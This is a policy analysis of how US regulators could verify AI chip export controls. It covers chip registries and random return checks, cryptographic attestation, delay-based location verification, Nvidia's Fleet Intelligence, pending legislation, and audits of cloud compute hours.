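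All of these figures are valid only if the registry is complete. BIS cannot select an unregistered chip for inspection, so inspectors also need to check that the chips they find in racks are in the registry. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early safeguards relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, a company could answer every request about its registered chips while running a second data centre full of unregistered ones.

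The draw must also be random and unpredictable to the owner. CNAS suggests checking riskier buyers more often and exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer. The extra checks make sense if BIS calculates the odds separately for each group. The exemption would leave some chips with no chance of selection, and smugglers would quickly learn to keep each purchase within that limit.

The last assumption is that staff recognise a false unit. If they caught only half of the swapped chips, BIS would need about twice as many checks to detect the loss of 500, and if they caught none, no sample would be large enough.

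### What to do after a failed check

A chip that does not arrive is a discrepancy, though the cause may be a lost parcel or an out-of-date registry. BIS should treat it as evidence about all 10,000 chips. If one of 59 randomly chosen chips is missing, the best estimate is that about 170 of the 10,000 are missing, though the true number could be far lower or several times higher. A second, larger sample would narrow the range.

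CNAS says that BIS could investigate the owner and previous owners, visit the owner's premises, or issue a temporary denial order, which would stop the owner from buying more controlled chips. Avellar and Grunewald would follow a failure with an investigation or an inspection on site. Neither paper sets out the order of work, but warehouse and nuclear practice suggests one:

1. Freeze the records. BIS copies the owner's register and the registry entries before anyone can edit them, and the owner stops moving equipment.
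2. Search the spare-parts store, the loading dock and every other site the owner controls, all at nearly the same time.
3. Examine the repair and transfer papers, starting with the copies held by the repairer, the courier and the receiving site.
4. Recount independently. The counters should not work for the owner or know the expected total, and they should test each chip's cryptographic identity where they can.
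5. Classify the discrepancy by its cause.
6. Correct the registry if the explanation holds up, or open an enforcement case if it does not.

In the worked example, an investigator might find the four missing serial numbers in the other approved site's log at the third step. The investigation could then end, and only the transfer record would need correcting.

During the investigation, BIS could stop more chips from arriving by delaying pending licences and by issuing a denial order. The exporter could also refuse to supply the customer, although Megaspeed continued to receive Nvidia hardware after Nvidia said it had stopped selling to the company. The host government could help keep the remaining chips in the country by refusing export permits. A hold on all shipments would be excessive for one late parcel, but reasonable if several chips were missing or the owner had sent a forgery.

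The evidence needed to close a case depends on the explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would settle it | Registry entry |
|---|---|---|
| Timing, wrong location or recording error | The chip itself, with a reply that matches the key on file | Corrected site, owner or date |
| Repair | The repairer's own log, with the old and new serial numbers | Old chip in repair or scrapped, replacement linked to it |
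| Scrapping | A recycler's certificate listing serial numbers, and photographs or remains | Scrapped |
| Theft or accident | A police or insurance report made at the time | Lost |
| False identity | A failed cryptographic test, or a label that someone has moved | Original chip still missing |
| Diversion | The chip at an unauthorised site, or records of its sale | Diverted, with a reference to the enforcement case |

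A police report explains why a chip is missing but does not show where it went. The registry should keep lost chips on file indefinitely so that a repairer or inspector can recognise one that turns up later. BIS could also set a time limit for investigating and reporting a difference, as the US nuclear rules do by allowing 60 days. Without a limit, an owner could keep a case open by promising more paperwork.

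### Disruption and confidentiality

Owners will object to pulling expensive chips out of working servers. CNAS replied in 2023 that data centres already do this whenever a chip fails. It estimated that about 5 per cent of chips fail each year, or 100 in every 2,000, whereas BIS would request one in 2,000.

Later evidence weakens that reply somewhat. Avellar and Grunewald took their replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, or nine chips in every 2,000, from *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which covers two and a half years of errors on a US research system. At that low rate, a worldwide programme would add about one swap for every nine that already happen, which is still a small burden.

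The burden is much greater when BIS wants to verify a single site. A data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year at that rate, so requests for another 59 would more than double its swaps. A request for 2,590 chips would cover more than 50 years of normal replacements. Returns therefore suit sampling a few chips from each of many owners, and an inspector who needs to check thousands in one building should visit it. Returns are also harder with newer hardware. In Nvidia's latest rack systems, several processors share a board, so the owner may have to send the whole board to return one chip.

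Confidentiality is a reasonable worry because the registry would show how much computing power each company had and where it kept it. Competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services would all want that information. The 2025 draft has owners email their spreadsheets to BIS, which is not a secure way to send it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an online platform, and note that BIS already keeps export filings confidential. Auditors' access could be limited to the entries for the site they were checking.

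The chip in the parcel carries less risk. Its main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the chip should not contain a customer's data or model weights. Some owners may still hesitate to reinstall a chip that has been held overnight at a US embassy, so BIS could let the owner's representative watch the inspection.

### Foreign owners and governments

To maintain a chip registry, the US would ask foreign companies to report sales to other foreign companies. Convergence Analysis, a group that evaluates AI policy proposals, finds precedents for making American organisations report transfers of military technology, but none for enforcing reports of transfers between two foreign organisations. The US could threaten to cut off future chips to anyone who refused, but Convergence Analysis expects this to cause substantial pushback from allies worried about American surveillance.

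The November 2026 rule gives BIS an easier way to set up a registry in some countries. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the licence requirement for the five newly added countries covers transfers within them as well as shipments to them. BIS could make registration and short-notice returns conditions of each licence, which the buyer would accept before receiving any chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, all among the five. Supporters of a registry can ask for one in comments on the rule, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review.

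Licence conditions would not cover chips delivered before the rule, or recipients with a US parent company, which can avoid the licence requirement by reporting. In a country such as Germany, where ordinary shipments need no licence, BIS would need either a new regulation like the 2025 draft or the agreement of that country's government.

Local law can also conflict with the deadline. Exporters in Malaysia must obtain a permit and give 30 days' notice before moving chips that are not on the country's list of strategic items, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). Many Malaysian data centres are in Johor, across the border from Singapore. If BIS asked an owner there to send a chip to the US embassy in Singapore within 48 hours, the owner could not lawfully comply. BIS would need to receive Malaysian chips in Malaysia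 or negotiate an exemption.

The Malaysian permit could still be useful to a registry. It covers goods passing through the country as well as exports, so it creates a record of departures that neither the chip's owner nor the US government controls. BIS could compare the registry with Malaysia's permits if the two governments agreed to share data.

### BIS capacity and paid auditors

BIS has few people to do any of this. In 2025 it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist, and as of May 2024 it reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers. It made about 1,000 end-use checks worldwide in 2021 across all controlled products, and nine-tenths of those were post-shipment verifications. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, July 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit which found that regulators were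 not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

CNAS put the cost of a full programme at $11 million to $12 million a year, most of it fixed:

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 33 staff: 3 in a central office and 1 in each of 30 offices abroad | $9.9 million |
| Cameras and scanners | $0.12 million |
| Reserve stock of 100 chips | $0.8 million |
| 5,000 inspections at $200 each | $1 million |
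| Total | About $11.8 million |

A pilot that used some of BIS's existing inspections could cost less than $1 million. The full programme would cost about a fifth of the $55 million that Grunewald and Fist say BIS spends on export enforcement. The agency's total budget was $191 million in 2025, and the administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027. If Congress provided close to that amount, BIS could afford the programme.

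These estimates allow about ten minutes to inspect each chip but exclude the much longer work of investigating one that does not arrive. If 1 per cent of 5,000 requests failed, BIS would have 50 cases a year to pursue, many of them in Asia. Embassies and trade offices would also need secure storage and trained staff. Because of these demands, Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few places.

Private auditors could do much of the checking. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (2026), Onni Aarne and Grunewald propose that importers of certain goods be required to hire a for-profit auditor, which BIS would accredit and oversee. The auditor would be responsible for detecting possible diversion, through inspections or any other effective method. BIS already relies on independent laboratories to test chips before they go to China, but it has no system yet for accrediting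 auditors to look for chips after export.

The importer would be paying its own auditors, who may lose a client if they find missing chips. The alleged search for a "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro case suggests that some customers would seek one out. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself, changing them regularly, and having the importer pay a fixed fee whatever the result.

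BIS could also check an auditor by drawing chips at random from those the auditor had recently passed and requiring the owners to produce them. If 5 per cent of the auditor's passes were false, 59 of these checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one, as long as BIS's own staff could recognise a false chip.

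## Checking a chip's location and identity remotely

Sending a chip to an embassy takes it out of service for a day or more, and CNAS's cost estimate for its programme assumed only 5,000 inspections a year. The manufacturer or BIS could check a running chip every day over a network. Attestation confirms which chip is replying, and the reply time puts an upper limit on its distance. Both checks work only if the chip is plugged in.

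### Attestation step by step

Only a chip's secret key can sign its replies, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures.

1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key in each chip, where other software cannot read it, and records the matching public key.
2. A verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key, together with measurements of its firmware (the software built into it), and sends back the result.
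4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key in the manufacturer's records. It also confirms that the reply contains the number it has just sent, and compares the firmware measurements with the manufacturer's reference values.

The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise an owner could record one valid reply, sell the chip and replay the recording at every later check.

In remote attestation, a chip signs a challenge with its secret key. The signature does not reveal the key, so someone who sees it cannot copy the chip's identity the way they could copy a serial-number label. A valid reply therefore shows that the genuine chip was switched on and connected when the challenge arrived, even if its label is wrong. Attestation alone does not show where the chip is or who is using it.

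### Working out distance from delay

GPS is an unreliable way to locate a chip in a data centre because satellite signals often can't get through the walls and people can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brass and Aarne put the cost of faking GPS at about $200. They prefer to time the chip's replies to "landmark" servers at known places.

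Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel out and back, so

**maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2**

If a chip replies to a server in 1 ms, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than 100 km, Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

A slow reply can come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested connection. A 20 ms round trip, for example, shows only that the chip is within 2,000 km. Indirect cable routes and routers also add delay. Because these delays can only lengthen the measured time, the server should send several pings and use the fastest reply. If the replies take 3.1, 1.4 and 1.2 ms, the chip is within 120 km. An unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 pings per server.

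Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. Suppose servers A and B are 150 km apart and each gets a reply from the chip in 1 ms. A's reply alone places the chip within a circle of about 31,400 square kilometres. With B's reply, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, a lens 50 km wide and 132 km long that covers about 4,500 square kilometres. A third server off to one side could shrink the area further.

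BIS needs more precision where permitted and restricted locations are close together. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server in under 20 ms cannot be there. The hypothetical data centre in Malaysia should easily meet that limit. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a server on the Taiwanese side would need a reply in under 1.3 ms to rule out the mainland. The design note recommends especially dense networks of landmarks in Taiwan and South Korea for this reason.

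Engineers can draw smaller circles by measuring how long signals actually take to travel between landmarks. The design note proposes a distance limit that holds for about 95 per cent of such measurements. In the other 5 per cent, the circle would exclude the server's true location, so a chip near a border could appear to have crossed it. The note therefore recommends waiting for a consistent pattern over hours or days before flagging a chip. Repeated measurements will not help if a local internet provider always sends domestic traffic through another country. In that case, the landmark operators would have to ask the provider about its routes.

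### Accuracy and cost

Researchers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype successful but rudimentary, and give no accuracy figure. The design note's figures come from research on ordinary internet-connected machines. Kohls and Diaz (2022) achieved a median error below 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, so up to half of the estimates could have been off by more than that. Sheng and colleagues (2024) reported similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

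These results are accurate enough to identify a chip's country in most of the world, but not its building. If the hypothetical data centre moved 40 chips to another site in the same city, the measurements would probably look the same.

Determined owners can also interfere with the measurements, though IAPS thinks a chip registry would make this impractical at scale for most parties other than nation states.

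IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware alone at up to $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top of that range is close to the $11.8 million CNAS budgeted for its inspections, and it would pay for repeated checks on every chip that is online.

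### Updating the inventory

A registry of chips and owners could store the result of each check:

| Result | Evidence | Registry entry | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Valid signature and a fast reply to a server near the recorded site | Present, with the date | None |
| Location unclear | Valid signature but a slow reply | Identity confirmed, location open | Repeat the test or use a closer server |
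| Wrong place | Valid signature, and a reply too fast for the chip to be at its recorded site | Discrepancy | Look for an unreported transfer |
| Duplicate identity | Valid signatures from the same key in two distant places at once | Identity in doubt | Examine both devices and the manufacturer's records |
| Silent | No reply | Date of the last confirmed reply | Compare with the owner's declared status |

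A "wrong place" result requires a landmark close to where the chip has gone. If a chip recorded in Malaysia replies to a server in Tokyo in 5 ms, it is within 500 km of Tokyo and cannot be in Malaysia. But if BIS has no landmarks in China, a chip there would reply slowly to every server and be marked "location unclear". Most smuggled chips would therefore be marked "location unclear" or not reply at all, so BIS should not treat a short list of "wrong place" results as evidence of little smuggling.

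A duplicate identity is more serious than a duplicate label because it could mean that someone has extracted a secret key from a chip. If so, the manufacturer would need to find out how it happened and whether other keys are at risk.

A chip may fail to reply for many innocent reasons. In the worked example, the books list 958 chips: 946 are in the racks, 8 are in the spare-parts store and 4 are missing. If three servers with eight chips each are off for maintenance, the landmarks get 922 replies and 36 chips are silent. The operator's records can explain 24 of these as maintenance and 8 as spares, but someone still has to check them in person, because a silent chip in a cupboard looks the same over the network as one in Shenzhen. If the 4 missing chips were running at the other approved site, and it was far enough away, the landmarks would show that they were in the wrong place.

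Chips in transit and in warehouses cannot reply either. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips would not reply whether they were all in unopened boxes or smugglers had taken them to China and kept them offline. The replicas that allegedly fooled inspectors in the Supermicro case would not have replied, but neither would genuine servers in the same warehouse.

Mobile networks have an easier version of this problem. IAPS notes that they can refuse to register a phone whose identity number someone has reported as stolen. A phone is of little use without a network, so a thief has a reason to connect it. But an AI chip can train a model without ever connecting to an outside network, so a chip that doesn't respond to remote checks may still be working at full capacity.

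The longer a chip stays silent, the more likely it is to have been smuggled. Suppose that of 10,000 registered chips, 200 are silent for ordinary reasons and 20 because they were smuggled. One silent chip in 11 was smuggled. If 180 of the 200 are back online after two months, half of the chips that are still silent were smuggled. BIS could ask owners to declare in advance when a chip will be in storage or repair, and send a return request or an inspector when a silence is unexplained or lasts too long.

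### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. In December 2025 Nvidia described the product, later named Fleet Intelligence, as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". A small program on each server sends data on the chips' power use, temperature, workload, errors and software configuration to an Nvidia cloud service. The product can also produce inventory reports. The program is open source and cannot change a chip's settings.

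The software also runs attestation every day or on demand. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the company's own servers compare each chip's signed measurements with reference values and return a pass or a fail. A fail need not mean a forgery, because the check also covers whether the configuration is up to date. Support depends on the chip's generation:

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation |
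|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300, GB300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's newest data centre chips | Yes | Yes |

The lack of attestation for Hopper chips is a serious gap because so many are already abroad and because the H200, a Hopper chip, is the most advanced Nvidia chip that BIS has licensed for China. Researchers built their prototype on the H100, another Hopper chip, so the limit is probably in Nvidia's service rather than the hardware.

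The technical introduction describes grouping machines by the location where the customer enrolled them and does not mention timing their replies. However, a December 2025 news report carried in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* quotes an Nvidia official as saying the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the software's location readings.

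On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 data centre chips, a modest number given that Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Nvidia has not given a start date, according to Voltgrid News. It also has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or penalise customers who ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

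The requirement would cover a business like Megaspeed, but perhaps not a company that claims to buy servers for its own use, as Company-1 allegedly did.

Enrolment matters even more. If a neocloud buys 1,000 chips but installs the software on only 900, the dashboard could show 900 healthy chips and no discrepancy. Nvidia would have to compare the enrolled chips with its own and its distributors' sales records to notice the other 100. BIS should also get the results directly from Nvidia, since a customer could edit a report before handing it over.

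### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster are sponsoring it in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, the same month the court unsealed the indictment over the replica servers.

The version of the bill the committee approved would oblige the Secretary of Commerce to require location verification for exported advanced AI chips, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. This wording allows delay-based checks but doesn't require them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), facility inspections or company statements about the chips' locations would also be acceptable.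 Such statements are also called attestations, but they are unrelated to a chip's signed reply. If Commerce accepted company statements alone, the law might add little to the end-user statements that smugglers already falsify.

The bill as Cotton introduced it would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. BIS would need to explain when a chip's failure to respond counts as credible evidence. If exporters reported every chip that went offline, the few useful reports would be hard to find among thousands about chips being repaired or delivered.

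By November 2026 the bill was part of the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* quotes unnamed people as saying that congressional leaders had already agreed and that the bill had changed little in the negotiations. As of 4 December the leaders had not released the final text and Congress had not passed it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the measure as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the final wording may still leave Commerce a choice of methods.

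### The dispute over tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, but he has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's announcement is better evidence of feasibility, since a company would be unlikely to require foreign customers to use a location tool that it considered infeasible. The objection that the requirements are untested is harder to dismiss without published results from thousands of chips in working data centres.

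Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Some critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal to give the government access to encrypted communications. The comparison is weak for the basic check, because a signed reply and its timing do not give access to a customer's data. But any added software that communicates with outside servers can contain flaws, and making it mandatory would put the same flaw in many data centres at once. Publishing the code, as Nvidia has done, lets customers look for flaws.

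CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the law as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area). That would prevent Commerce from using this law to demand a kill switch, but would not itself stop a manufacturer from adding one.

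According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Foster plans to propose next year requiring owners to have a licence to operate advanced chips and requiring each chip to verify its licence before connecting. Opponents who fear that location checks are a first step towards remote control can reasonably point to this proposal, even though the present bill does not contain it.

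Privacy depends on how much information the software collects. A location check needs only the chip's identity and the timing of its replies, whereas Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia details of how busy a customer's chips are. CAIS Action Fund argues that chips already transmit plenty of data on temperature and power use. This suggests that location reporting is feasible, but it will not reassure customers who don't want to share that data. IAPS describes location verification as a way for owners to make claims that others can check, without letting anyone monitor them unilaterally. Owners will have less control over verification if the law or their supplier requires it. Nvidia could offer a separate audit tool that leaves out the performance data.

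American companies could also lose sales if foreign customers chose suppliers whose chips did not report their location. Supporters reply that the alternative, restricting exports to whole countries, would lose more sales. IAPS similarly argues that location checks could reduce the need for broad licence requirements. BIS could test the objection in Malaysia by offering faster licence approval to buyers who accept the checks. If most buyers still chose the slower route, the objection would look much stronger.

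In October 2026 Nvidia said that the authorities and the press had found only "insignificant" diversion, tiny compared with China's existing capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, publicly alleged diversion alone amounts to about 14 per cent of China's AI computing power, though courts have yet to test most of the allegations. Nvidia has also argued that location checks are not foolproof. *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper on the bill of the same name, accepts that software is easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that hiding a large data centre would mean falsifying the location of many thousands of chips. According to Infobae, CSET concluded in September that pings were the cheapest of the bill's three options.

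## Cloud computing: authorised customers who never hold a chip

Attestation and reply times can show that a chip is genuine and roughly where it is, but not whose work it is doing. Suppose the hypothetical data centre in Malaysia rents its 1,000 chips to cloud customers. An inspector finds every chip in its rack and gets a valid signed reply from each, so the discrepancy is zero. An unapproved company could still be training a model on 200 of them, because it needs only a login and a network connection.

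INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* attributes the account to the Wall Street Journal and adds that the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

To find an unapproved user, an auditor has to reconcile hours of use as well as chips.

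### From the chip to the customer

Several records lie between a chip and the company using it:

| Record | What it connects | Who usually keeps it | How the connection can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset register | Serial number to server and cluster | Cloud provider | Nobody updates it after a repair |
| Allocation log | Cluster and hours to an account | Cloud provider | Someone deletes entries or starts a job outside the system |
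| Account register | Account to a legal customer | Cloud provider or reseller | Several companies share one login |
| Resale records | Reseller's account to the reseller's own customers | Reseller | The provider has no right to see them |
| Identity file | Legal customer to its owners and ultimate parent | Whoever signed the contract | The customer is a shell company |
| Bills and payments | Account to chip-hours and a payer | Cloud provider and its bank | Someone else pays |

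An auditor can pick a chip and an hour at random, say 3 a.m. on 12 May, and work down the table. The asset register lists the chip in server 52, the allocation log shows server 52 assigned to account 118 at that hour, and the account belongs to a software company in Singapore. The auditor then has to find out who owns that company and whether it was doing the work for itself. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) similarly distinguishes the customer on the contract from whoever ultimately benefits from the computing.

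Subleasing is the hardest break to detect from the provider's side. Suppose an approved customer rents 300 chips for 90 days and quietly sublets 200 of them. The provider's log, bill and payment record are all accurate, and all of them name the approved customer. Only the customer's own books mention the other company. An auditor who can see those books can repeat the arithmetic one level down:

**hours bought = hours resold + own use + unused hours**

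The 300 chips give the customer 648,000 chip-hours. If the customer can document 216,000 hours of its own work, it has to explain the other 432,000. A provider can write this right of inspection into its contracts, but a chain of resellers may run through several countries, and any of them could refuse.

Shared accounts cause a similar problem inside a single contract. An approved company can give its password to a partner, and the provider will still have one account and one customer on file. Simultaneous logins from two countries are a reason to ask questions, although a relay service can make both appear to come from the same office. If a customer rents whole servers and manages them itself, the provider may not have records of the logins.

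### The compute provisioning audit

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers total the computation they supply to each customer. The provider would collect its allocation logs and its billing or usage records, tied to a unique identifier for each customer, along with any readings of how busy the chips were and how much power they drew. For each customer it would then calculate:

**computation = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips**

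Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the work achieved. If a provider cannot measure it, the provider could assume a standard value or estimate it from power use. The provider would add up each customer's jobs, check the total against the chip-hours it billed, and report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective and relatively invasive. Nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

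Their cross-check compares the provider's jobs with its bills. A customer who pays privately for an unlogged cluster would appear in neither, so the totals would still agree. The physical count helps because it shows how many hours the chips could have run, whether or not anyone recorded those hours.

Take an invented quarter at the Malaysian site, with all 1,000 chips present for 90 days:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
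|---|---|
| Available (1,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days) | 2,160,000 |
| Billed to approved customers | −1,500,000 |
| Idle or under maintenance | −400,000 |
| Unexplained | 260,000 |

One chip running throughout the quarter supplies 2,160 hours, so the unexplained time equals about 120 chips running day and night.

"Idle" has to mean that no customer had the chip. If a customer reserves a chip and leaves it unused overnight, the provider still bills for those hours. Counting them as idle too would count them twice and make the gap look smaller than it is.

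The average can also hide a short burst of heavy use. Running all 1,000 chips for 260 hours, just under 11 days, would produce the same 260,000 chip-hours, so the auditor needs the hourly log.

If the chips are H100s, which can each perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and they ran at 40 per cent utilisation, the unexplained computation is

**10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds × 120 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 operations**

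This is less than half a per cent of the 10^26 operations that the Diffusion Rule set as its threshold for controlling model weights. It is too little to train a leading model from scratch, but Avellar and Grunewald caution that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. The figure depends on the guess about utilisation, and halves if the true value was 20 per cent. Chip-hours require no such guess, so it makes sense to settle them first.

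### Explaining the missing hours

| Explanation | Type | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Free trials and promotional credits | Innocent | Credit ledger, matched to named accounts |
| The provider's own tests or model training | Innocent, if its licence allows it | Internal job logs, with the staff member and project |
| Failed jobs that the provider refunded | Innocent | Fault reports and credit notes |
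| Work done in March but billed in April | Innocent | The next quarter's first invoices |
| Servers entered as single chips | Innocent | Contract terms and the cluster's asset register |
| An employee running private work | Suspicious | Staff logins and job history |
| A customer kept off the books | Suspicious | Network traffic, power readings for each rack, and bank statements |

The fifth explanation could account for the whole gap. If 17 eight-chip servers ran all quarter and a clerk entered their server-hours as chip-hours, the bills would omit seven-eighths of the servers' chip-hours, or about 257,000.

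A dishonest provider would probably not leave a gap for the auditor to find. It could report 660,000 idle hours instead of 400,000, and the books would balance. Electricity readings offer a check on this. Assume that a chip draws 0.7 kilowatts when working and 0.1 when idle. The hidden work would use an extra

**260,000 hours × 0.6 kW = 156,000 kWh**

or about 14 per cent more than the chips should have used according to the false records. Real workloads vary, so a reading that is 14 per cent too high would justify an inspection of the logs but would not prove that there was a hidden customer.

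Explaining all 260,000 hours would not solve the subleasing problem, because sublet hours are among the 1.5 million that the provider billed correctly. The auditor can sample those by picking chip-hours at random and tracing each to the company that used it. As with returned chips, if 5 per cent of the hours are bad, 59 draws have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad hour. But a bad hour is harder to recognise than a false chip when the only evidence is a reseller's word.

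### What US export rules cover

Until November 2026, the rules on renting chips were far looser than the rules on selling them. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

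The November rule leaves that advice partly in place. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the site gives, or will give, companies based in China or other restricted countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to a single site or to sites networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt if the exporter reports it. The rule does not create a general list of approved cloud customers.

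The limit applies to the capacity a customer has at one time, but the proposed audit totals the work done over months. In the invented quarter, 120 H100s running throughout would be far below the limit, while all 1,000 running for 11 days would do about the same amount of work but exceed it. To check compliance with the limit, an audit would have to report each customer's largest allocation as well as its total work.

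BIS also says that an older rule, from 2023, already required a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company, and that this includes a company using more than half of a data centre's computing remotely. The two tests can give different answers. At about 16,000 units of performance per H100:

| H100s rented to one Chinese company | Performance | Above 12 million? | More than half the site? |
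|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 1,000 | 1.9 million | No | No |
| 600 of 1,000 | 9.6 million | No | Yes |
| 2,000 of 10,000 | 32 million | Yes | No |

The second test is disputed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention remote computing, and it treats BIS's reading as retroactive. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. If BIS is right, earlier arrangements such as Megaspeed's leasing to Alibaba may need to be reviewed again, depending on how much of each site the Chinese customer used.

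Both tests can cover indirect use. According to Holland & Knight, the new rule applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company on rented chips. The exporter is expected to ask the data centre whether restricted parties own or control any of its customers, directly or indirectly. National Law Review calls a refusal to answer a warning sign, while Holland & Knight and WilmerHale say BIS will presume the exporter knew of the prohibited use.

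Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue.

When a shipment needs a licence, BIS can go further and make limits on remote users a condition of approval. It can't do this for shipments that need no licence. The licence conditions for H200s in China already include such limits, though Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, expect the conditions to be hard to audit once the chips are there. BIS could attach similar terms to licences for Malaysia, such as requiring reports of chip-hours per customer. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration had already imposed customer checks case by case and through deals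 with individual governments.

Under a separate restriction, Americans who help train AI models may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for companies based in arms-embargoed countries. As Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's policy, this requirement depends on what the person knows, not on the number of chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

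The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over cloud access, letting it regulate remote use of controlled items, issue licences for that use and penalise violations. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). By 17 November the Senate had not passed the Act, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

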